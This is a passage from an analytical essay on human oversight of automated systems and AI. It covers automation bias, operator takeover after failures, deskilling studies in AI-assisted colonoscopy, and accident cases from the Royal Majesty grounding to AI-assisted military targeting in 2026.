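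This is common when the component is better than the person. A reviewer improves a component's yes-or-no decisions only if she corrects more wrong ones than she spoils right ones. If she overturns a share s of the correct decisions, that requires

(1 − r)d > rs.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the component's errors. At a reliability of 0.90, she does more good than harm as long as she overturns fewer than 5.6% of its correct decisions. At 0.98, the limit is about 1%. A reviewer who had been improving the results can therefore start making them worse because the component has improved, even if her judgment and effort stay the same. Automation bias would reduce this kind of damage, since a reviewer who approves everything never overturns a correct decision.

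*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, provides the broadest evidence, covering 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person and underperform it when that was the AI. The losses came in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks had better results. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI in them was far weaker than today's. AI is now the better partner in more tasks, so if the same pattern holds, losses in decision tasks should be more common.

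In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* makes that argument, citing the meta-analysis and a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. The article calls the effect "badbettering", after a German word for making something worse by trying to improve it. It suggests that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it and underestimate how good the AI is, even after seeing its accuracy figures.

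Several experiments fit this explanation. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber had 36 people look for financial fraud with an aid. They told some people that the aid was 100% reliable, told others that it was 90% or 80% reliable, and told the rest nothing about its reliability. Only people who believed it was 100% reliable followed it systematically. Telling people that the aid was wrong one time in ten was enough to make them choose when to follow it, although they had no way to know when it was wrong.

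In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people used an aid that was right about 93% of the time and gave a confidence level with each judgment. They still combined their judgment with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. Distrust of machines probably doesn't fully explain this. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, cite an experiment in which pairs of people with unequal ability also did worse than the better member. In their own study, people relied too little on a good aid and too much on a poor one, as if they had only partly adjusted to its quality.

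Averages hide large differences between people. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated recognition system. The help made them more accurate on average, but still less accurate than the system alone, although nearly half matched or beat it. Participants who trusted the system gained more from it than those who did not, but also accepted more of its errors. Training staff to be suspicious of such a system would lead them to accept fewer of its errors, but also to benefit less from its help.

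The weak form of claim (c) is therefore well supported for decisions where the component is more accurate than the person, but the evidence does not support the strong form, that the pair does worse than either alone, as a general rule. That outcome requires a reviewer who accepts many of the component's errors and also rejects many of its correct answers.

### Looking for a peak in between

Claim (b), that escaped errors peak at an intermediate reliability, has the least direct evidence. To support it, an experiment needs to test at least three levels of reliability and find that more errors escape at a middle level than at those on either side. A lower detection rate is not enough, because the number of missed errors can still fall when errors become rarer. In the 2005 experiment with pictures of luggage, people missed a much larger share of the tools when tools were rare, but the number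 of missed tools per 1,000 pictures fell from 35 to 3.

The 1993 cockpit simulation comes closer to showing an increase in missed malfunctions. Its average detection rates imply that about 5% of all malfunctions went undetected with automation whose reliability changed, and that about 8% would have gone undetected with the more reliable of the two constant settings. But the more reliable automation was also more predictable, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of reliability and predictability.

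Dell'Acqua's experiment comes closest to measuring a dip in performance at intermediate reliability. It tested enough reliability levels to detect one, and recruiters' confidence-weighted score was lower with the 85% system than with the 75% system or the nearly perfect one. The dip is small and barely significant, and it almost disappears when the score counts only their decisions and ignores confidence. Recruiters with the 85% system still scored higher than those with no AI, so the result gives no reason to prefer a useless system to a good one.

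None of this rules out a peak at higher reliability, where many current AI systems operate. Researchers who work on hospital and aviation systems want people tested with good, mediocre and poor AI before an organisation relies on it, according to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Such tests need more cases as the AI improves. Observing 100 AI errors takes 400 reviewed cases at 75% reliability, but 10,000 at 99%. Planting extra errors would reduce the number of cases needed, but it would also make the AI less reliable and so change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure.

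## Taking over when the automation fails

A reviewer who notices a failure in the automation running an aircraft or a chemical plant has more to do than a clerk who corrects a wrong amount on an invoice and moves on to the next one. She must work out what state the system is in, choose a response and carry it out by hand, perhaps for the first time in months, while the system keeps changing. Researchers call someone in this position "out of the loop". She has often lost situation awareness, an operator's current knowledge of what the system is doing and what will happen next.

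### Why good automation makes takeover harder

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem, and is mainly about process plants such as chemical works. Bainbridge argues that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as possible and leave them whatever nobody has worked out how to automate. Operators are then left to watch the automation and take over in abnormal conditions, which requires abilities that people acquire and keep by running the plant themselves.

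An operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation run the process may take over like a beginner. She will also find it hard to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy correction.

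The operator who takes over also needs to know how the plant behaves. People learn this by trying things and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand. Later operators would not have that experience.

Finally, she needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. An operator in control remembers her own predictions and decisions as well as the readings, and that picture takes time to build up. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within a minute of an alarm doesn't have that time.

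Taking over is also harder than ordinary operation because something has usually gone wrong, and the automation may have hidden the fault. If a controller keeps compensating for a slow leak, the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate, and the operator has to take over when the plant is in its worst condition. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because training has to replace the practice operators miss when failures are rare. Where alarms are frequent, operators practise as part of their normal work. Suppose five crews share a plant. If the automation fails once a week, each crew takes over about ten times a year, but if it fails once a year, each crew takes over only once every five years on average.

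Whether that investment is worthwhile depends on a calculation like the one for escaped errors. The number of failed takeovers is the number of failures multiplied by the share that operators mishandle. If an upgrade cuts failures from ten a year to one, but the share mishandled rises from 5% to 50%, the plant still averages one failed takeover every two years. If the share rises to less than 50%, the plant has fewer failed takeovers than before, even though its operators are out of practice. Training is most valuable where a single failed takeover would be a disaster.

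Bainbridge's other remedies depend on how much time the operator has. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the automation should do it. If a failure can develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, only a reliable automatic response will work. She thought nobody should build a plant whose failure would be unacceptable without one. For slower failures, well-drilled manual responses can give the operator more time. These responses matter most when nobody can stop the process, as on Air France 447 in 2009, when the pilots had to take over in mid-flight.

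Operators could keep their skills by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. But a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to work out what to do when the instructions don't cover the situation.

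### How much of the task to automate

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by small studies and examples from industry. It does not measure how much worse people are at taking over when the automation has been doing more of the work. To study that, researchers needed a way to compare amounts of automation.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages, according to the part of a person's work that it takes over:

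- *Gathering information*, as when a hospital system draws attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms.
- *Analysing information*, as when it combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
- *Selecting an action*, as when it recommends a treatment.
- *Carrying out the action*, as when an automatic pump delivers the drug.

Automation can do more or less of the work at each stage. For example, it might offer a doctor several treatments, recommend one, or start one unless she objects. The degree of automation is higher when the system covers later stages or does more within a stage. Researchers can rank many systems this way, but this definition doesn't settle whether a system that makes a complete diagnosis is more automated than one that does a little at every stage.

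According to the "lumberjack effect", a higher degree of automation improves results while the automation works but makes them worse when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base the claim on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them had helped to write. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

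For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the systems by degree of automation and compared that ranking with the results. The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The table shows the averages.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.337 |
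| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the benefit is better established than the drawbacks. In five of the nine experiments on takeover, people did worse after more automation. Situation awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments that measured it and rose in two. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, only the improvement in routine performance would have passed the usual 5% threshold.

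These averages show how consistently the results pointed one way, but little about the size of the effects. When an experiment compared two systems, any statistically significant difference counted as 1 or −1, however small, and any other difference counted as 0. A plant manager therefore could not use the −0.337 to estimate how many more takeovers would go wrong.

Another weakness of the situation awareness figure is that it combines two kinds of evidence. In some experiments, researchers asked people what they knew about the system. In others, the meta-analysis treated errors such as following wrong advice as signs of poor awareness. In those experiments, poor awareness cannot explain the errors, because the errors are the only evidence for it.

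### The step from analysis to action

The meta-analysis also separately examined six experiments comparing automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also selected an action. In these experiments, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that the risk is greatest when automation starts choosing what to do because, they argued, choosing actions themselves helps people keep track of the situation.

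This would make a useful design rule, but the −0.90 is based on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from Dietrich Manzey's group. In one, the life-support experiment, students followed wrong diagnoses about equally often at all three degrees of automation. But when the aid broke down completely, students tended to do worse by hand if it had been doing more for them. A higher degree of automation may therefore reduce a person's ability to take over even when it does not make them more likely to accept wrong advice.

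The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, although some earlier researchers had recommended a medium degree as the best compromise. It advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where a failed takeover would be serious, even though routine performance would probably be lower as a result.

### The dispute over professional crews

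Most participants in these experiments were students who had trained for a few hours. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone else. Two used military personnel, in one case on tasks outside their expertise, one used airline pilots, and one used air traffic controllers. Only the study of controllers measured takeover after a failure, and the meta-analysis recorded no effect of the degree of automation in that study. The meta-analysis therefore contained almost no evidence either way about how professionals take over.

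*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported an experiment in which crews of licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full plant simulator. The researchers compared testing the pressure-relief equipment manually with testing it under three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

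Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect properly, because the support system never failed. A valve in the plant did not close, but the computer went on supporting the crew as designed. More capable support might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. A proper test would have removed the support or made it give wrong instructions. Similarly, invoice software that flags a supplier's mistake is doing its job, and the clerk's response doesn't show how she would manage if the software broke down.

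They also objected that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect an effect, and that it did not measure routine performance. The researchers measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

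Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They later argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. Automation can work as designed and still mislead a crew, for instance when a faulty sensor feeds it false data.

The reply is persuasive about takeover because the crews never lost their support, so the experiment cannot show what happens when crews do. The experiment does count against the idea that automating a procedure always makes professionals lose track of the plant, although it measured awareness only indirectly. The operators' own reports deserve some weight, but a crew may feel out of the loop and still perform well.

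Researchers have not settled whether the lumberjack effect occurs in skilled, complex work, or how large it is there. To find out, they would need to give enough professional crews different degrees of support, then remove it without warning. Even a clear result from nuclear crews might not apply elsewhere, because these crews practise emergencies in simulators, the remedy Bainbridge recommended. They may therefore cope with failures that operators who never practise could not handle.

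### Doctors without their AI

Experiments that last an afternoon can show whether people lose track of a situation, but not whether they lose a skill over months or years. The best-known evidence on skill loss with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

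*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

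The study was observational, and the introduction of AI was not the only change during it. Poland suspended its national screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work could explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

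The results with AI also suggest that something else was happening. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the earlier 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In randomised trials, AI has raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. Either the doctors' own performance had fallen too far for the AI to make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had become less favourable. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

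Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. They may have become used to the AI's marks and searched less carefully on days without them. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors become less motivated and less focused, and cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they had AI. If the cause is such a habit, performance should recover once the AI is gone.

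In a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested what happens after doctors stop using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth, such as an adenoma) of 5 mm or more.

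| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. They suggested that the Polish effect might be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

This is reassuring, but it does not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to about five percentage points. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which lasted years, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Some of them performed only a few examinations in the last phase.

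*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Across 4,712 examinations, half with AI and half without, it found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them. This suggests that alternating between days with and without AI is not enough to cause a fall in detection. As in Norway, however, doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have hidden a decline.

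*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, notes that in the Japanese study, doctors in the rooms without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The difference may instead come from the patients, since the study did not assign them to rooms at random and large cancers are usually hard to miss. Still, the result shows that a stable overall detection rate could hide a change in which growths doctors find.

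Reviews published later in 2026 leave the question open. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treats that evidence as an early signal. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the studies inconsistent. The evidence so far suggests that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill, but a smaller or temporary loss is still possible.

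Such a loss would matter more if doctors often worked without the AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 examinations at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell by 0.7 points at the others, so the AI's apparent benefit was about 4.9 points. Suppose that AI adds 4.9 points when it is on, and that the whole Polish fall of six points is real and applies when it is off. Average detection would still improve if the AI was on for more than about 55% of examinations. This is a rough comparison between very different health systems, and it counts a tiny adenoma the same as a dangerous one.

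The calculation also assumes that doctors have a skill to lose. An editorial published with the American study warned that trainees could come to depend on AI, which would hide their lack of skill until the AI was removed. Programmers who learn to program with AI agents may face a similar problem. Bainbridge raised this concern about later generations of operators. The Polish, Norwegian and Japanese studies cannot address it because the Polish doctors were all highly experienced, the Norwegian trial required at least 100 previous colonoscopies, and the Japanese study excluded examinations by novices.

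## Accidents in which people relied on faulty automation

Accident investigations show how people treat automation in their ordinary work, whereas mistakes in a simulator hurt nobody and participants may suspect that the experimenters have planned a failure. Investigators can often reconstruct what the component did, what its human reviewer could have seen and how long they had to act. Investigations usually find several causes besides misplaced trust.

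### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The main account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

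The ship's GPS receiver lost its satellite signal soon after departure because the cable to its antenna had come loose. As designed, the receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates. The error grew by only about half a mile an hour, so no single hourly position looked wrong.

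The receiver chirped for one second when it lost the signal, then displayed "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen. The officers all knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The receiver could also have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

Loran-C, a separate system that used radio signals from stations on land, showed the correct position after the grounding. The officers regarded it as a backup, and the second officer testified that he did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. If the GPS error grew steadily, it was already about 14 miles by then. He may have misremembered, like the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that had never appeared.

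At about 6:45 p.m., a radar target appeared where the chief officer expected to find the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, but he later told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy. The target was probably a different buoy. The second officer took over at 8 p.m. His lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. He also told the captain, falsely, that he had seen the next buoy. The GPS showed the ship on course, and he thought the radar might have missed the buoy.

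The captain telephoned or visited the bridge six times that evening. He checked the positions marked on the chart and the map on the radar screen, but both depended on the GPS, as did his officers' reports about the buoys. His checks could have revealed a steering error, but not a GPS error.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them in it, and deficiencies in the system's design and procedures. It also blamed the second officer for not acting on several signs that the ship was off course. The accident fits the half-trust account closely because the officers trusted equipment that normally worked, though they had hours to check it and another instrument on board showed the ship's position.

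### Patriot crews and the USS Vincennes

The US Army's Patriot system tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and can fire at them automatically or wait for an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system misclassified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as missiles, so Patriot batteries shot them down, killing three airmen.

Operators can judge a target by its course, speed and electronic emissions, and by whether it answers a coded radio signal, as friendly aircraft should. A British board of inquiry found that the crew who fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The battery's full communications equipment had not arrived, and the Tornado did not answer the signal, probably because its equipment for doing so had failed.

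*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a review of Patriot by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board found a series of human and technical failures, including displays, software and operating rules that did not suit the mission. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgment. In some of the incidents, however, an operator had to confirm the target and did, which is a commission error.

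The board also noted how many friendly aircraft the system had to classify correctly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missile alerts alongside nine real ones. About three in ten alerts would then have been wrong, even though the system classified 99.99% of sorties correctly.

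These shootdowns only partly fit the half-trust account. Kahn and colleagues point out that Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged operators to trust it. But even a suspicious operator would have had little time and few ways to check, and would have known that waiting could get her own crew killed.

The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, but its training and doctrine favour human decisions. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, and a missile from an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. They would have done better to trust Aegis more. The case shows that giving people the final say does not prevent this kind of error, although a handful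 of disasters is too few to establish whether the Army's or the Navy's policy is safer.

### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 Max

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings returned to normal within about a minute, but by then one of the pilots had pulled the nose up. The aircraft soon stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the ocean a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

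The pilots noticed at once that the autopilot had stopped. They also had a stall warning, which at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds. But the warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back.

French investigators concluded in their 2012 final report that the crew had made inappropriate control inputs, had not followed the procedure for unreliable speed readings and had never recognised the stall. The pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude in these conditions. Kahn and colleagues emphasise the confusing rush of alerts and the concern that Airbus's protective automation had made pilots too dependent on it.

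Air France 447 was therefore mainly a failed takeover from the autopilot. Automation bias may also have contributed, because the investigators thought the pilot might have followed guidance bars on his display that at times indicated he should pull up. The half-trust account explains why he had so little practice at flying by hand, but not why he didn't correct his mistake during four minutes of warnings and falling altitude.

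The Boeing 737 Max is a poor example of automation bias, though Kahn and colleagues also use it to illustrate how design can cause the bias. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The pilots fought the software, and at least in the first crash they could not have trusted it too much, because Boeing had not told them it existed. The NTSB found that the pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed they would when it assessed the hazard. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms this was abuse, because the designers had not considered what they were leaving the pilots to deal with.

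### A test driver and Tesla owners

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. When it predicted a collision, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added to prevent the car from braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

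Uber relied on the test driver to cover these gaps. She was watching a television programme on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of test drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers seldom looked at the recordings.

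Unlike the Uber driver, who was a paid employee with one job, the drivers using Tesla's Autopilot were ordinary customers who took no test. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. After trying it in 2016, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, admitted in an email that he had driven past motorway exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". Kahn and colleagues add that the first American to die in an Autopilot crash, later that year, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Autopilot had failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

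The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later examined nearly 1,000 Tesla crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part, and it concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which it had enough detail, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

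In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that added more prominent alerts and could suspend the steering feature for inattentive drivers. Drivers could ignore some of these changes. NHTSA began investigating whether the recall was adequate in April 2024. It also opened two investigations into Tesla's more advanced software, Full Self-Driving, one in October 2024 after crashes in poor visibility and another in October 2025 after reports that cars had run red lights.

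### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military planned to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, based on four anonymous sources. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to a summary by Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

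A Special Operations Command analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and it had combined public information with intercepted signals. The analyst then used AI again to write up the answer as a standard intelligence report. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product. Readers who would have questioned a chatbot's answer therefore had no obvious reason to question the report.

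The published facts don't establish whether the episode was a case of automation bias, although Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes it as an apparent textbook example. Nobody has reported what the analyst checked, what contrary evidence was available, or how often the chatbot had been right before. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that some intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

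Later reviewers caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. It was a close call, but the review worked, probably because boarding a Chinese ship was serious enough for officials to recheck the evidence. They might not have rechecked the evidence for a routine report.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 120 children to more than 150 people in total. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled software for intelligence and command.

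Press accounts agree that old data played a part but disagree about the role of AI. According to a CNN report relayed by Military Times, US Central Command took the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. The military also missed a note identifying the building as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review cites outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system, though the headline blames only the AI system.

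Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign also blamed people, not AI, in interviews for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If Maven correctly processed an out-of-date record, the software worked as designed, but its users may still have relied on it too much. A reviewer who checked the target only against that record would have found no discrepancy, just as the Royal Majesty's captain found none when he compared one display of GPS data with another.

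Lack of time is another possible cause. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. But if each needed only ten minutes of checking, about 20 analysts each working one eight-hour shift could have checked them all, so any shortage of time was also a shortage of staff. Commanders could also have done much of the work before the war. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it, according to The Decoder.

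The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026, though members of Congress had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that officials would withhold them until after the November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This change suggests that the earlier version did not do enough to expose old data, but it does not establish what caused this strike.

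Keating also cites an investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine into Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The outlet's sources said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp", although the system was wrong up to 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputes this account. If it is accurate, the main problem was that the officers' superiors had accepted a known rate of errors that harmed other people, rather than that the officers misjudged the system's reliability.

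### Over-trust and the other causes

The table gives rough ratings of how much each cause contributed to the cases with published official findings.

| Case | Over-trust | Poor interface | Lack of time | Inadequate training | Management decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Major | Major | Minor | Major | Some |
| Patriot | Some | Some | Major | Major | Major |
| Air France 447 | Minor | Major | Some | Major | Some |
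| Uber, Tempe | Major | Minor | Minor | Some | Major |
| Tesla Autopilot | Major | Major | Minor | Major | Some |

The half-trust account best fits accidents in which over-trust was a major cause and lack of time was not, such as the Royal Majesty grounding, the Tempe crash and many of the Tesla crashes. A reviewer who checked properly could probably have prevented the harm in those cases. Greater care would not have been enough without more time and better information in the Patriot shootdowns, or without different training in the Air France case.

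Even in the cases that fit best, someone other than the reviewer had made checking harder or less likely. Nobody connected the Royal Majesty's alarm, Uber had its driver work alone, and Tesla allowed drivers to stay disengaged for long periods. Direct management pressure, such as a manager telling staff to check less, is harder to find in these reports than decisions that had the same effect.

An organisation can also trust a component too much when the people who use it do not. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. Many of them had complained that the software showed shortfalls they could not explain, but they had no authority to correct the record. The Post Office trusted the software and concluded that hundreds of them were thieves.

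### What accidents cannot show

Investigators study accidents, so they rarely learn how people behaved when nothing went wrong. If drivers were inattentive in 60% of crashes involving a partly automated car, but also during 60% of uneventful driving, the crash figure would not be evidence that inattention raised the risk. The Royal Majesty's second officer did not normally check the GPS against Loran-C, and he had passed through the same shipping lanes before without running aground.

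NHTSA noted that Tesla mostly received crash data when an airbag or similar device had deployed, which happens in only about 18% of the crashes reported to American police. A count of Autopilot crashes therefore leaves out many minor ones, as well as every case where a driver corrected the car in time.

Reviewers' successful catches become public mainly when they are dramatic. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. Historians know about him because acting on the warning could have started a nuclear war, and CNN heard about the Chinese ship because aircraft were in the air. Nobody writes a report about a clerk who notices that an invoice for £1,800 says £8,100. A collection of accidents therefore makes reviewers look worse than they are, and can't be used to estimate how often they catch errors.

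Hindsight causes a different problem, because people who know the outcome of an event tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in experiments in the 1970s. A reader who knows that the Royal Majesty will run aground tends to see every strange light as a warning, but the second officer saw the lights one at a time during an ordinary watch.

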